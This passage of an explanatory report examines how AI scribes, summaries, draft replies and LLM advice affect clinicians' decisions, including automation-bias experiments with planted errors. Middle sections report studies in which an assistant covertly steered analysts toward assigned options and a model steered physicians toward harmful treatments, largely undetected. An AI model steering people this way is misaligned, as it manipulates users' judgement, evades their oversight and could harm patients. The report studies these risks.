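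The failures were concentrated in information about allergies and medication, which prescribing depends on. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one consultation, the clinician says aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the note describes the rash under the heading of physical examination. The description may be accurate, but a later reader will give a doctor's observation more weight than a patient's account over the phone, and may see no need to examine the skin.

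None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would often supply names and dates in a real clinic. Excluding invented names and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. The standard of review creates much more uncertainty. When Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing model's instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample had a failure. Hospitals should therefore be wary of comparing vendors' error rates.

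Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of the notes they examined, close to the 18% that the Davis physicians reported, although the two teams worked in very different ways. The audits differed more in the proportion of errors that were omissions, which was 54% to 86% in earlier audits and 23.1% in this one.

A low error rate per sentence can hide a much higher rate per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found that 1.47% were hallucinations, and 44% of those could have affected diagnosis or management. If each note had 30 sentences and errors occurred independently, 36% of notes (1 − 0.9853³⁰) would contain at least one hallucination, and 18% would contain one that could affect diagnosis or management. Real errors probably cluster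 in the same notes, which would lower both figures.

Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that counted hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and in 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note takers on five standardised cases, and HealthDay (2026) reports that the AI notes scored lower for quality. TechTarget describes a study by researchers at the University of Virginia and elsewhere in which AI notes also scored lower for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. *For the record*, however, found that AI notes score well for organisation and that reviewers often prefer them. Whether an AI scribe leaves the next clinician better informed probably depends on who would otherwise have written the note. Someone taking notes for a study is likely to be more thorough than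 a doctor writing up the last visit of a long day.

### Chart summaries

A chart summary selects information from notes like these, letters, test results and the rest of the patient's record. It determines which diagnoses the doctor reads first, which old events appear at all, and whether "possible asthma, never confirmed" becomes "asthma". Any of these may affect which drug or test the doctor chooses and whether they open the original documents.

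Omissions are harder to notice in a summary of a new patient's record than in a scribe's draft of a visit note. A doctor can check the draft against their memory of the visit, but checking the summary properly means doing the reading it was supposed to save.

Software can partly check an AI-written summary. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which the best AI checker, with access to the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated summaries of hospital stays. Because this kind of checker examines each statement in turn, it does not check for facts the summary omits. Fox and colleagues address this weakness in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

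An accurate summary can also influence a doctor through what it puts first. Suppose a breathless patient's record includes a long flight last week and a diagnosis of anxiety from nine years ago. One summary opens with "58-year-old man, recent long-haul flight, now breathless", and another with "58-year-old man with a history of anxiety, now breathless". The flight suggests a clot, and the anxiety suggests a panic attack. Both openings are true, and a complete summary would give both facts further down. The choice of opening plausibly changes which test a doctor orders first, but an audit that counts errors cannot detect this effect.

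Errors may also spread from one document to the next. In a test with simulated medication histories, *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* found 46 errors in 2,160 items of information, one of which recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. The next prescriber might ask about allergies if the field were empty, but an entry of "none known" suggests that somebody has already asked.

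Suppose 5% of a scribe's drafts contain a serious error, which is close to the Davis figure, and doctors correct four out of five of those drafts. One signed note in a hundred would then contain a serious error, and a patient with 12 visits in a year would have an 11% chance of having at least one such note in the record. Later summaries may repeat the error. A doctor who finds the same false diagnosis in a visit note, a summary and a referral letter may count three sources when there is only one. This is only a plausible route to harm, as Taylor and colleagues and Fox and colleagues examined drafts but did not follow any error through to a later decision.

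### Draft replies to patients

Many patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and a generative AI system can draft the reply. Suppose a man who had hip surgery three weeks ago writes that his calf has been sore since Tuesday and asks whether he can take ibuprofen. A sore calf after hip surgery can mean a blood clot. The draft can address the soreness, the ibuprofen or both, and its wording affects how urgent the reply sounds. If it covers only the ibuprofen, a hurried doctor may correct the dose and send it without noticing the possible clot. The doctor may then not call the man in, and the man may decide to wait without knowing the risk.

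In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested how LLM drafts affect doctors' replies to simulated messages from patients with cancer. When oncologists edited the drafts, their final replies were closer in content to the drafts than to replies that doctors wrote from scratch. This is direct evidence that a draft can change medical advice even when a doctor has edited it.

Anchoring is one explanation. Doctors may also have kept a paragraph because it was useful and they would not have had time to write it. A study could separate the two by asking doctors to record their advice before they open the draft. If a doctor recorded "come in today" and the edited reply omits it, the draft has probably changed the doctor's judgement. An extra paragraph about diet, however, may only have saved typing. The distinction matters to a hospital because some of what a draft adds may be advice that patients should already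 have been getting.

### Answers to clinical questions

When a doctor asks an LLM about a case, the next test, drug or referral may depend on which diagnoses or treatments the answer lists, in what order, and how confidently. The answers can be badly wrong. PPC Land (2026) reports on a study from Stanford and Harvard researchers who gave 31 LLMs 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had sought advice. The study assessed the models' answers before any doctor had considered them. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of the cases, and even the best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases.

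In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors respond to AI advice. They showed 50 US physicians an electrocardiogram and a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and short of breath after a morning walk. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment, and after each one they could consult OpenAI's GPT-4 and change their answer. For two of the questions everyone saw the same prepared response, and for the other two they could ask GPT-4 anything.

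| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

That is a net gain of about 35 correct answers out of 200. Much of it came from the question of where to send the patient. At first, 12% of the physicians chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% wanted the patient to come back in a week.

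The trial randomised only which patient each physician saw, and every physician received the advice. It is therefore good evidence that the advice did not widen the gap between the two patients, but weaker evidence of how much difference the advice itself made. Some physicians might have corrected themselves if asked to think again, though that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gain. GPT-4 also received a written description of the electrocardiogram that pointed out its subtle abnormality, while the physicians had to spot it themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, because the patient's overall risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

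The advice was good in this case but inconsistent. When Goh and colleagues entered the same prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the wrong answer that most of the physicians had given at first.

Fluent wording may make AI advice more persuasive than it deserves to be. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which convincing explanations of wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 21% in the group they affected most. Physicians' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The evidence on qualified doctors conflicts, however, because NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians did worse when the advice they could consult contained deliberate errors.

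### When several answers are reasonable

Many clinical questions have more than one defensible answer. Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, gives the example of a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear disease to explain them. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that a researcher put the case to GPT-4. It recommended growth hormone treatment when asked to answer as a paediatric endocrinologist, a specialist in children's hormones. Given the same facts but asked to answer as a health insurer's representative, it made a scientifically grounded case for refusing treatment.

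A doctor who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to think it wrong. In a hospital product, the developer or the hospital may set the AI's role in instructions that the doctor never sees, and those instructions could favor saving money or selling more treatment.

Kohane also decided which patient should come first in each of 200 pairs of simulated patients, and compared his choices with those of three models. All three often agreed with him on straightforward pairs, but much less on ambiguous ones, especially when both patients had urgent needs. GPT-4 sometimes contradicted its own earlier answers. Kohane was the only expert, so a model that disagreed with him was not necessarily wrong. But the results suggest that the advice a doctor gets may vary most between models, and even between attempts with the same model, when the doctor is unsure.

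*¿Cuánto te fías de tu Claude?* (2026), published by the Spanish medical news site Redacción Médica on 31 October 2026, warned that Anthropic's AI model Claude can steer people between reasonable but debatable options and leave them thinking that the choice was theirs. The article appears to be based on Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), published four days earlier, which studied 50 professional analysts, none of them clinicians. The Spanish summary attributes the steering to the way Claude was built, but in the experiment the researchers had told Claude what to favour.

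The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to evaluate an advice scheme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each had to make several decisions on which experts could reasonably differ, such as whether to measure success by yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each decision, the assistant was randomly assigned an option to argue for. It was not allowed to misrepresent the data, and the analysts did not know about the random assignment.

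They chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. If they followed the assistant equally often whichever option it favoured, switching the favoured option from the first to the second raised the chance of choosing the second from 14% to 86%. Under the test for influence, this means D(o) differed from D(o′) in at least 72% of decisions.

*Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, also reports that analysts who had stated a preference before the assistant argued its case switched in 60% of cases when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% justified at least one choice with an argument the assistant had made first, sometimes in nearly the same words, but only 15% said where the argument came from. About half of those who answered a final survey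 felt that the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the assistant's.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that following a good argument is not the same as giving up one's judgement, and both options were sound. The influence on the final recommendation was also weaker. When the assistant favoured expanding the scheme, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. In the researchers' main analysis, the effect on the overall recommendation was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. According to Mediafax, the researchers' explanation is that the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and a fixed threshold for success. If clinicians behave similarly, a tool that favours one option may have the least influence where a guideline sets a clear cut-off and the most where the guideline leaves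 the choice open. That is a guess until someone runs the experiment with clinicians, who know their patients and are accountable for what happens to them.

An ordinary accuracy test cannot detect this kind of influence. Suppose 1,000 patients have moderate depression, and either medication or talking therapy would be acceptable for each of them. Two versions of a tool differ only in which treatment they favour, and doctors follow them as often as the analysts did.

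| | Version that favours medication | Version that favours therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who receive medication | 860 | 140 |
| Patients who receive therapy | 140 | 860 |
| Recommendations that an examiner would accept | 100% | 100% |

The choice of version changes the treatment of 720 people, even though both versions get the maximum score. This matters because the options differ in side effects, costs and how much of the patient's time they take. When the medical case for two options is about equal, the patient's preferences ought to decide. A doctor who leans toward one treatment affects only his own patients, but a popular tool could push thousands of consultations in the same direction.

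Averages can also hide influence. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* examined how clinicians chose radiotherapy doses with an AI tool that was not a chatbot. After seeing its recommendations, they adjusted 57% of their decisions for patients with lung cancer and 47% for those with liver cancer. Yet most comparisons of doses before and after showed no significant overall shift. Increases for some patients can offset decreases for others, so a hospital that looked only at the average dose could conclude that the tool had no influence.

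### Advice that aims at harm

The analysts' assistant could argue only for sound options, but *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), studied what happens when an AI system works against the doctor. In the study, 225 neurocritical care physicians from 42 countries made a series of decisions about anonymised patients in their field, the intensive care of people with severe brain injury or disease. Without knowing it, each physician used the same model in two conditions. In one, the model steered them towards correct options, and in the other, towards options that an expert panel had judged harmful.

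The physician Hudes reports in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the physicians made the harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when given the steered advice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was aligned with good care. The share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Greater clinical experience gave no clear protection.

The experiment measures how far a hostile system could mislead doctors, but not how often they encounter one. The cases were also on paper, whereas at a bedside a nurse might object to an order, or the patient might visibly get worse after the first bad decision. Because the doctors had AI advice in both conditions, the comparison does not show how well they would have done without it.

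Even so, the evidence is hard to dismiss, because the physicians were specialists deciding cases in their own field and were free to reject the advice. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the steered advice, 141 reported nothing unusual about the system. Two of the 225 said they suspected it of steering or manipulating them.

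## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice in experiments?

An AI tool can mislead doctors just by being wrong sometimes. To study this, researchers plant mistakes in a tool's advice and score clinicians' decisions. Because the researchers choose how many mistakes to plant, the results do not show how often clinicians receive wrong advice in practice.

### Reading scans with a wrong suggestion

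Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to report how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI system but was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

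| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. These radiologists rejected about one in five correct suggestions, which is under-reliance, so they were not copying blindly. Some wrong ratings in the second column may have been their own mistakes, which can't be ruled out because nobody rated the images without a suggestion. But such mistakes could explain gaps this large only if the 12 images were unusually hard.

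Wrong AI suggestions affected experienced radiologists less, but even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of the images with wrong suggestions correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a real clinic could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers, it was 19 both times.

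In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide among trainees. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, written as reports without images, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had one version with a sensible estimate and another with a wrong estimate, 33 to 80 percentage points apart, and each resident saw only one version of each case. Residents chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or another scan in a few months.

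| Residents | Correct next step, sensible estimate | Correct next step, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In cancer cases, the junior residents chose the correct next step in 12 of 25 answers when the estimate was wrong and in 23 of 25 when it was sensible. The senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about as well with either estimate.

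Senior trainees resisted wrong advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. A written report states the findings in words, so a resident who knows the rules can work out the category and see that an estimate is far off. A radiologist looking at an image must first decide what is there, and a wrong suggestion can influence that step too. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment may also have made the simulated system more convincing. Each group of residents had only ten people, and the researchers scored their answers against the agreed view of two radiologists because the invented patients had no biopsy results.

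The residents often noticed that something was wrong. Their median confidence in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4 when its estimate was sensible and 2 when it was not. But in 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still chose a next step that fitted the estimate. A hospital that audited only the diagnosis would have counted those cases as successes.

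In these three experiments the AI suggested something false, but it can also mislead clinicians by missing something real. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The missing prompt seems to have changed where readers looked as well as what they concluded, which makes such omissions hard to correct with a reminder to think again. The study was small, and the researchers put more errors in the test set than a reader would normally meet.

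### Biased predictions, with and without an explanation

Neither of the two experiments with BI-RADS ratings shows how the participants would have done without advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how their participants did without it. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine case descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

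Two of the cases came without AI and served as the baseline. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. According to The Hospitalist, the ninth included a consultation by a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to see an image-based explanation with each prediction, because regulators had recommended explanations to help clinicians catch a model's errors.

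| Advice | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. Explanations reduced that loss by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Explanations may therefore help a little, but even a 7.2-point benefit would not have made up for the 11.3-point loss.

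One possible reason is that the clinicians were not looking for bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. An explanation is most useful to someone who already suspects that the prediction is wrong. Another reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction, so they may look persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

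### When wrong advice cancels out the benefit

With a baseline, it is possible to estimate how many mistakes a tool can make before it does more harm than good. Let *a* be the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when the advice is right, *b* the loss when it is wrong, and *e* the share of cases in which it is wrong. The average change in accuracy is

(1 − *e*)*a* − *eb*,

which is positive only if

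*e* < *a*/(*a* + *b*).

As a rough approximation, treat the standard model as right advice and the biased model as wrong advice. Without explanations, *a* is 2.9 and *b* is 11.3, so the break-even point is 2.9/14.2, or 20%. For 1,000 diagnostic judgements, the balance looks like this:

| Share of wrong advice | Extra correct judgements | Extra wrong judgements | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.1 | 11.3 | +14.8 |
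| 20% | 23.2 | 22.6 | +0.6 |
| 30% | 20.3 | 33.9 | −13.6 |

With explanations, *a* is 4.4 and *b* is 9.1, which raises the break-even point to 33%. The inputs are too uncertain to conclude that this is a considerable improvement. Without explanations, the confidence interval is 0.5 to 5.2 points for *a* and 7.2 to 15.5 points for *b*. The break-even point would be 3% with the lowest *a* and highest *b*, and 42% with the highest *a* and lowest *b*. Both combinations are unlikely, but a hospital should not treat 20% as a safety limit.

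The calculation also depends on several assumptions. The standard model was probably wrong in some cases, so 2.9 points may understate the gain from correct advice. The biased model may have been right about some of the three conditions, so 11.3 points may understate the loss from wrong advice. The formula treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but clinicians who rarely see a tool fail may check it less, which would raise *b* as *e* falls.

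Finally, it counts every judgement equally. Suppose a mistake caused by wrong advice does three times as much harm as a mistake avoided through right advice, perhaps because the tool tends to miss dangerous conditions and to help with mild ones. The condition becomes *e* < *a*/(*a* + 3*b*), and the break-even point drops from 20% to 8%. Two hospitals that accept the same experimental results could therefore make different decisions about using the tool if they weigh these harms differently.

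### Physicians with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, is the full report of the trial of 44 physicians that NEJM Clinician summarised. The trial recruited only physicians who had already been trained in AI. They came from several institutions in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Such training seems an obvious remedy if two-thirds of clinicians do not know that AI can be biased.

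Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

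| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the reasoning score must have been about 28 points lower on the other three. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the remaining 30% were unaffected, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on the cases with errors. This estimate is rough, because the physicians who consulted ChatGPT may have been the ones who found the cases hardest.

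The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training do not make physicians immune to wrong AI advice. But as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained comparison group, so it does not show that the training was useless. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The same team has since tested warning cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

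### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In all these experiments, clinicians had to spot the mistake from the case alone. On a ward they would also see what happens to their patients, which might teach them that a tool is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether seeing outcomes has this effect in two online experiments with people who said they worked as doctors, 105 in the first and 118 in the second.

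Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each one in turn, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on whether the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

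At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each label from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second. The table gives the numbers of recoveries the average doctor would have seen at those rates.

| Experiment and label | Treated (recovered) | Untreated (recovered) | Rated effectiveness | Correct answer |
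|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high sensitivity | 27 (19) | 3 (1) | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, low sensitivity | 17 (12) | 13 (3) | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, high sensitivity | 23 (16) | 7 (5) | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, low sensitivity | 11 (8) | 19 (13) | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the label also limited what the doctors could learn. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to nearly all the "high sensitivity" patients, leaving only about three untreated, too few to judge what the drug added. They had a fair comparison for the "low sensitivity" patients, and their rating for that group was almost exactly right. But by then they had withheld an effective drug from 13 of those 30 patients. About five more would have recovered if the doctors had treated them as often as the "high sensitivity" patients.

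A lack of evidence cannot explain the ratings in the second experiment. The average doctor saw about 70% of "low sensitivity" patients recover both with the drug (8 of 11) and without it (13 of 19), but still rated the drug at 47. Ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, although the drug worked in only one. Many doctors may have reported how often treated patients recovered without comparing them with untreated patients, which would be a mistake about cause and effect that people also make without AI. The AI's labels added a gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two groups.

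In the first experiment, the doctors' general attitude to AI and their view of this system's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug. A hospital may therefore learn little about how much its staff rely on a tool by asking whether they trust it.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label could have been sensible. The doctors knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. Medicine also trains doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of the first few decisions, but a weaker one of the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 results. Still, doctors in practice have much more information about each patient than a label.

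### Would a colleague have misled them too?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors, so a fall in accuracy after wrong AI advice does not by itself show that doctors are especially susceptible to machines. Sánchez describes a supporting experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, without describing the labels as AI-generated.

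According to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, the right response to advice depends on how accurate the adviser is relative to the doctor, and on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. In any one case, a doctor and a tool can be in one of four situations:

| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor alone would be right** | They agree, and the advice changes little | The doctor should reject the advice and may be misled |
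| **The doctor alone would be wrong** | The doctor should accept the advice and may wrongly dismiss it | Shared mistakes reassure both, while different ones could prompt a second look |

Experiments with planted errors concentrate on clinicians who follow wrong advice, but rejecting correct advice can matter just as much. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of the physicians had GPT-4 as an extra resource. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A physician who simply adopted GPT-4's answers would probably have done better on average, at least on these cases. The trial did not measure why GPT-4 helped physicians so little, but its researchers suggested that physicians dismissing correct suggestions could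 be one explanation.

Overlap is less obvious, so take 100 invented cases. A doctor working alone gets 80 right, and a tool gets 90 right.

| How their mistakes overlap | Cases where they disagree | Tool right | Doctor right | Best possible score together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool fails only where the doctor makes the same mistake | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| The tool and the doctor never fail on the same case | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

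In the first row, the doctor should always defer, because every disagreement is the doctor's own mistake. Vigilance would not catch the tool's ten errors, since the doctor would have made them too. In the second row, deferring is still right in two out of three disagreements, but a doctor who always defers will misdiagnose ten patients they would otherwise have diagnosed correctly, so each disagreement is worth investigating. The tool is equally accurate in both rows, so the doctor cannot decide how to treat its advice from its accuracy alone.

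### What the comparison group can answer

The experiments with wrong advice also differ in what they compare it with:

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Comparison | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | Right advice | 37 to 60 points |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half | Right advice | 17 points for the next step |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 | Unmodified advice | 14 points, averaged over all six cases |
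| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 | No advice | 11 points |

In terms of the test for influence, the first three experiments compare decisions made with two different outputs, D(o) and D(o′). Only the last compares decisions made with an output to decisions made with none, D(∅). All four provide evidence of influence, but only the last can show that clinicians would have been better off without the tool's wrong advice.

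In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the control group scored 84.9% with unmodified advice and the group given planted errors scored 73.3%, but nobody knows what the same physicians would have scored alone. If they would also have scored 84.9%, sound advice added nothing, and the planted errors led physicians away from answers they would otherwise have got right. If they would have scored 73.3%, the group with errors did no worse than it would have done unaided, and the gap between the groups measures how much sound advice helps. If they would have scored 65%, advice that was wrong half the time was still better than none.

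Comparison with the control group therefore cannot show which of the four situations each physician was in. That would require recording each physician's own diagnosis before they saw the advice, or adding a third group with no AI. The trial also cannot show how far GPT-4o's mistakes overlap with physicians' own, because the researchers chose the errors. GPT-4o's natural mistakes may fall mostly on cases that physicians also find hard, or on cases where any physician would recognise the mistake. The trial does show that the quality of the advice affected physicians with training, even though they were free to ignore it, and that they did not reliably reject the bad advice. That is enough reason for a hospital to care about a tool's error rate, even if a colleague's mistakes would have had the same effect.

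### From written cases to real patients

All of this evidence comes from test cases in which nobody could be harmed. Clinicians may take more care with a real patient, but they may also have less time. Rohan Khera and colleagues expected time pressure to worsen errors from automation bias, according to their editorial accompanying Jabbour and colleagues' study, as quoted by AuntMinnieEurope. We cannot tell from test cases which effect is larger.

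The high share of planted errors could also bias the results in either direction. Someone who sees a tool fail in half of the cases has good reason to become suspicious, so clinicians might follow a rare mistake more often than these experiments suggest. But most tools that hospitals would consider using make far fewer errors, so the overall falls in accuracy exaggerate what an average patient would experience. Most of the samples were also small. Qazi and colleagues had 22 physicians in each group, and the junior residents' results on cancers came from ten people and five invented cases.

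Developers have since replaced the language models in these experiments with more accurate ones. Clinicians using the newer models should see wrong advice less often, but they may be no less likely to follow it when they do. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and clinicians follow half of its mistakes, affecting 50 patients. If a new version is wrong in only 20 cases and clinicians still follow half of its mistakes, 10 patients are affected. But if they come to trust the new version so much that they follow 90% of its mistakes, 18 patients are affected. The new version is still clearly safer overall, even though clinicians now catch only 2 of its 20 mistakes, compared with 50 of 100 before. An accuracy test of the new model would show the fall from 100 mistakes to 20, but not how many of the remaining mistakes clinicians would catch.

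## What happens to reliance and skill in real care?

In a vignette experiment, clinicians have to consider the advice researchers give them. At work they can skim it, overrule it or never open the tool, and over months they may also change how they work without the tool. Studies in working clinics have found a good deal of under-reliance and little sign of wholesale copying, although they could easily have missed subtler influence.

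### Traces of a chatbot in doctors' notes

Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without a referral. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviews patients on their phones before the consultation and writes a report for the specialist. The report covers the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests and treatment. The trial analysed 2,069 patients who had been randomly assigned to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The 111 specialists read each report for about 15 seconds. Their consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with patients who had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes with patients who had not used it.

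Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. They took 576 notes from visits with PreA and 300 from visits without it, trained a classifier on two-thirds of them to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the rest. The classifier's F1 score was 0.57 (P = 0.81), which they call compelling evidence against direct adoption.

F1 combines precision, the share of notes labelled "PreA" that really came from PreA visits, with recall, the share of PreA notes that the classifier found. Labelling each note by coin toss would find half of the PreA notes, and 66% of the "PreA" labels would be correct, because 66% of all the notes came from PreA visits. The F1 would then be 2 × 0.66 × 0.50 / (0.66 + 0.50), or 0.57. If PreA was the target class, the classifier did no better than a coin toss.

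This is good evidence that few of the chatbot's phrases ended up in the specialists' notes. But the trial was designed to make copying difficult, with the report shown only on the patient's phone. We can infer little from it about hospitals where the AI's text is already in the record, one click away from the note.

The test can also barely detect changed decisions. In an invented example, a doctor sees 100 patients with stomach pain and, without a report, diagnoses 50 with gastritis and 50 with reflux. With a report, the doctor changes ten diagnoses from gastritis to reflux and ten others from reflux to gastritis. Twenty patients now have a different diagnosis, but the two sets of notes look the same, so no classifier could separate them. Tao and colleagues also found no significant difference in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments, but those counts would not change if a doctor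 ordered a scan instead of a blood test.

They also compared the reports with the specialists' notes. The two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and about as often on the history and tests. They disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, and in the rest the specialist had left that part of the note blank. When that part was filled in, the note agreed with the report more than nine times in ten. The report may have swayed the specialist, or PreA and the specialist may have agreed because they heard the same patient describe the same symptoms. To find out, researchers could have the control patients talk to PreA too, but withhold their reports from the specialists. If specialists agreed less often with reports they had not seen, the difference would measure the chatbot's influence.

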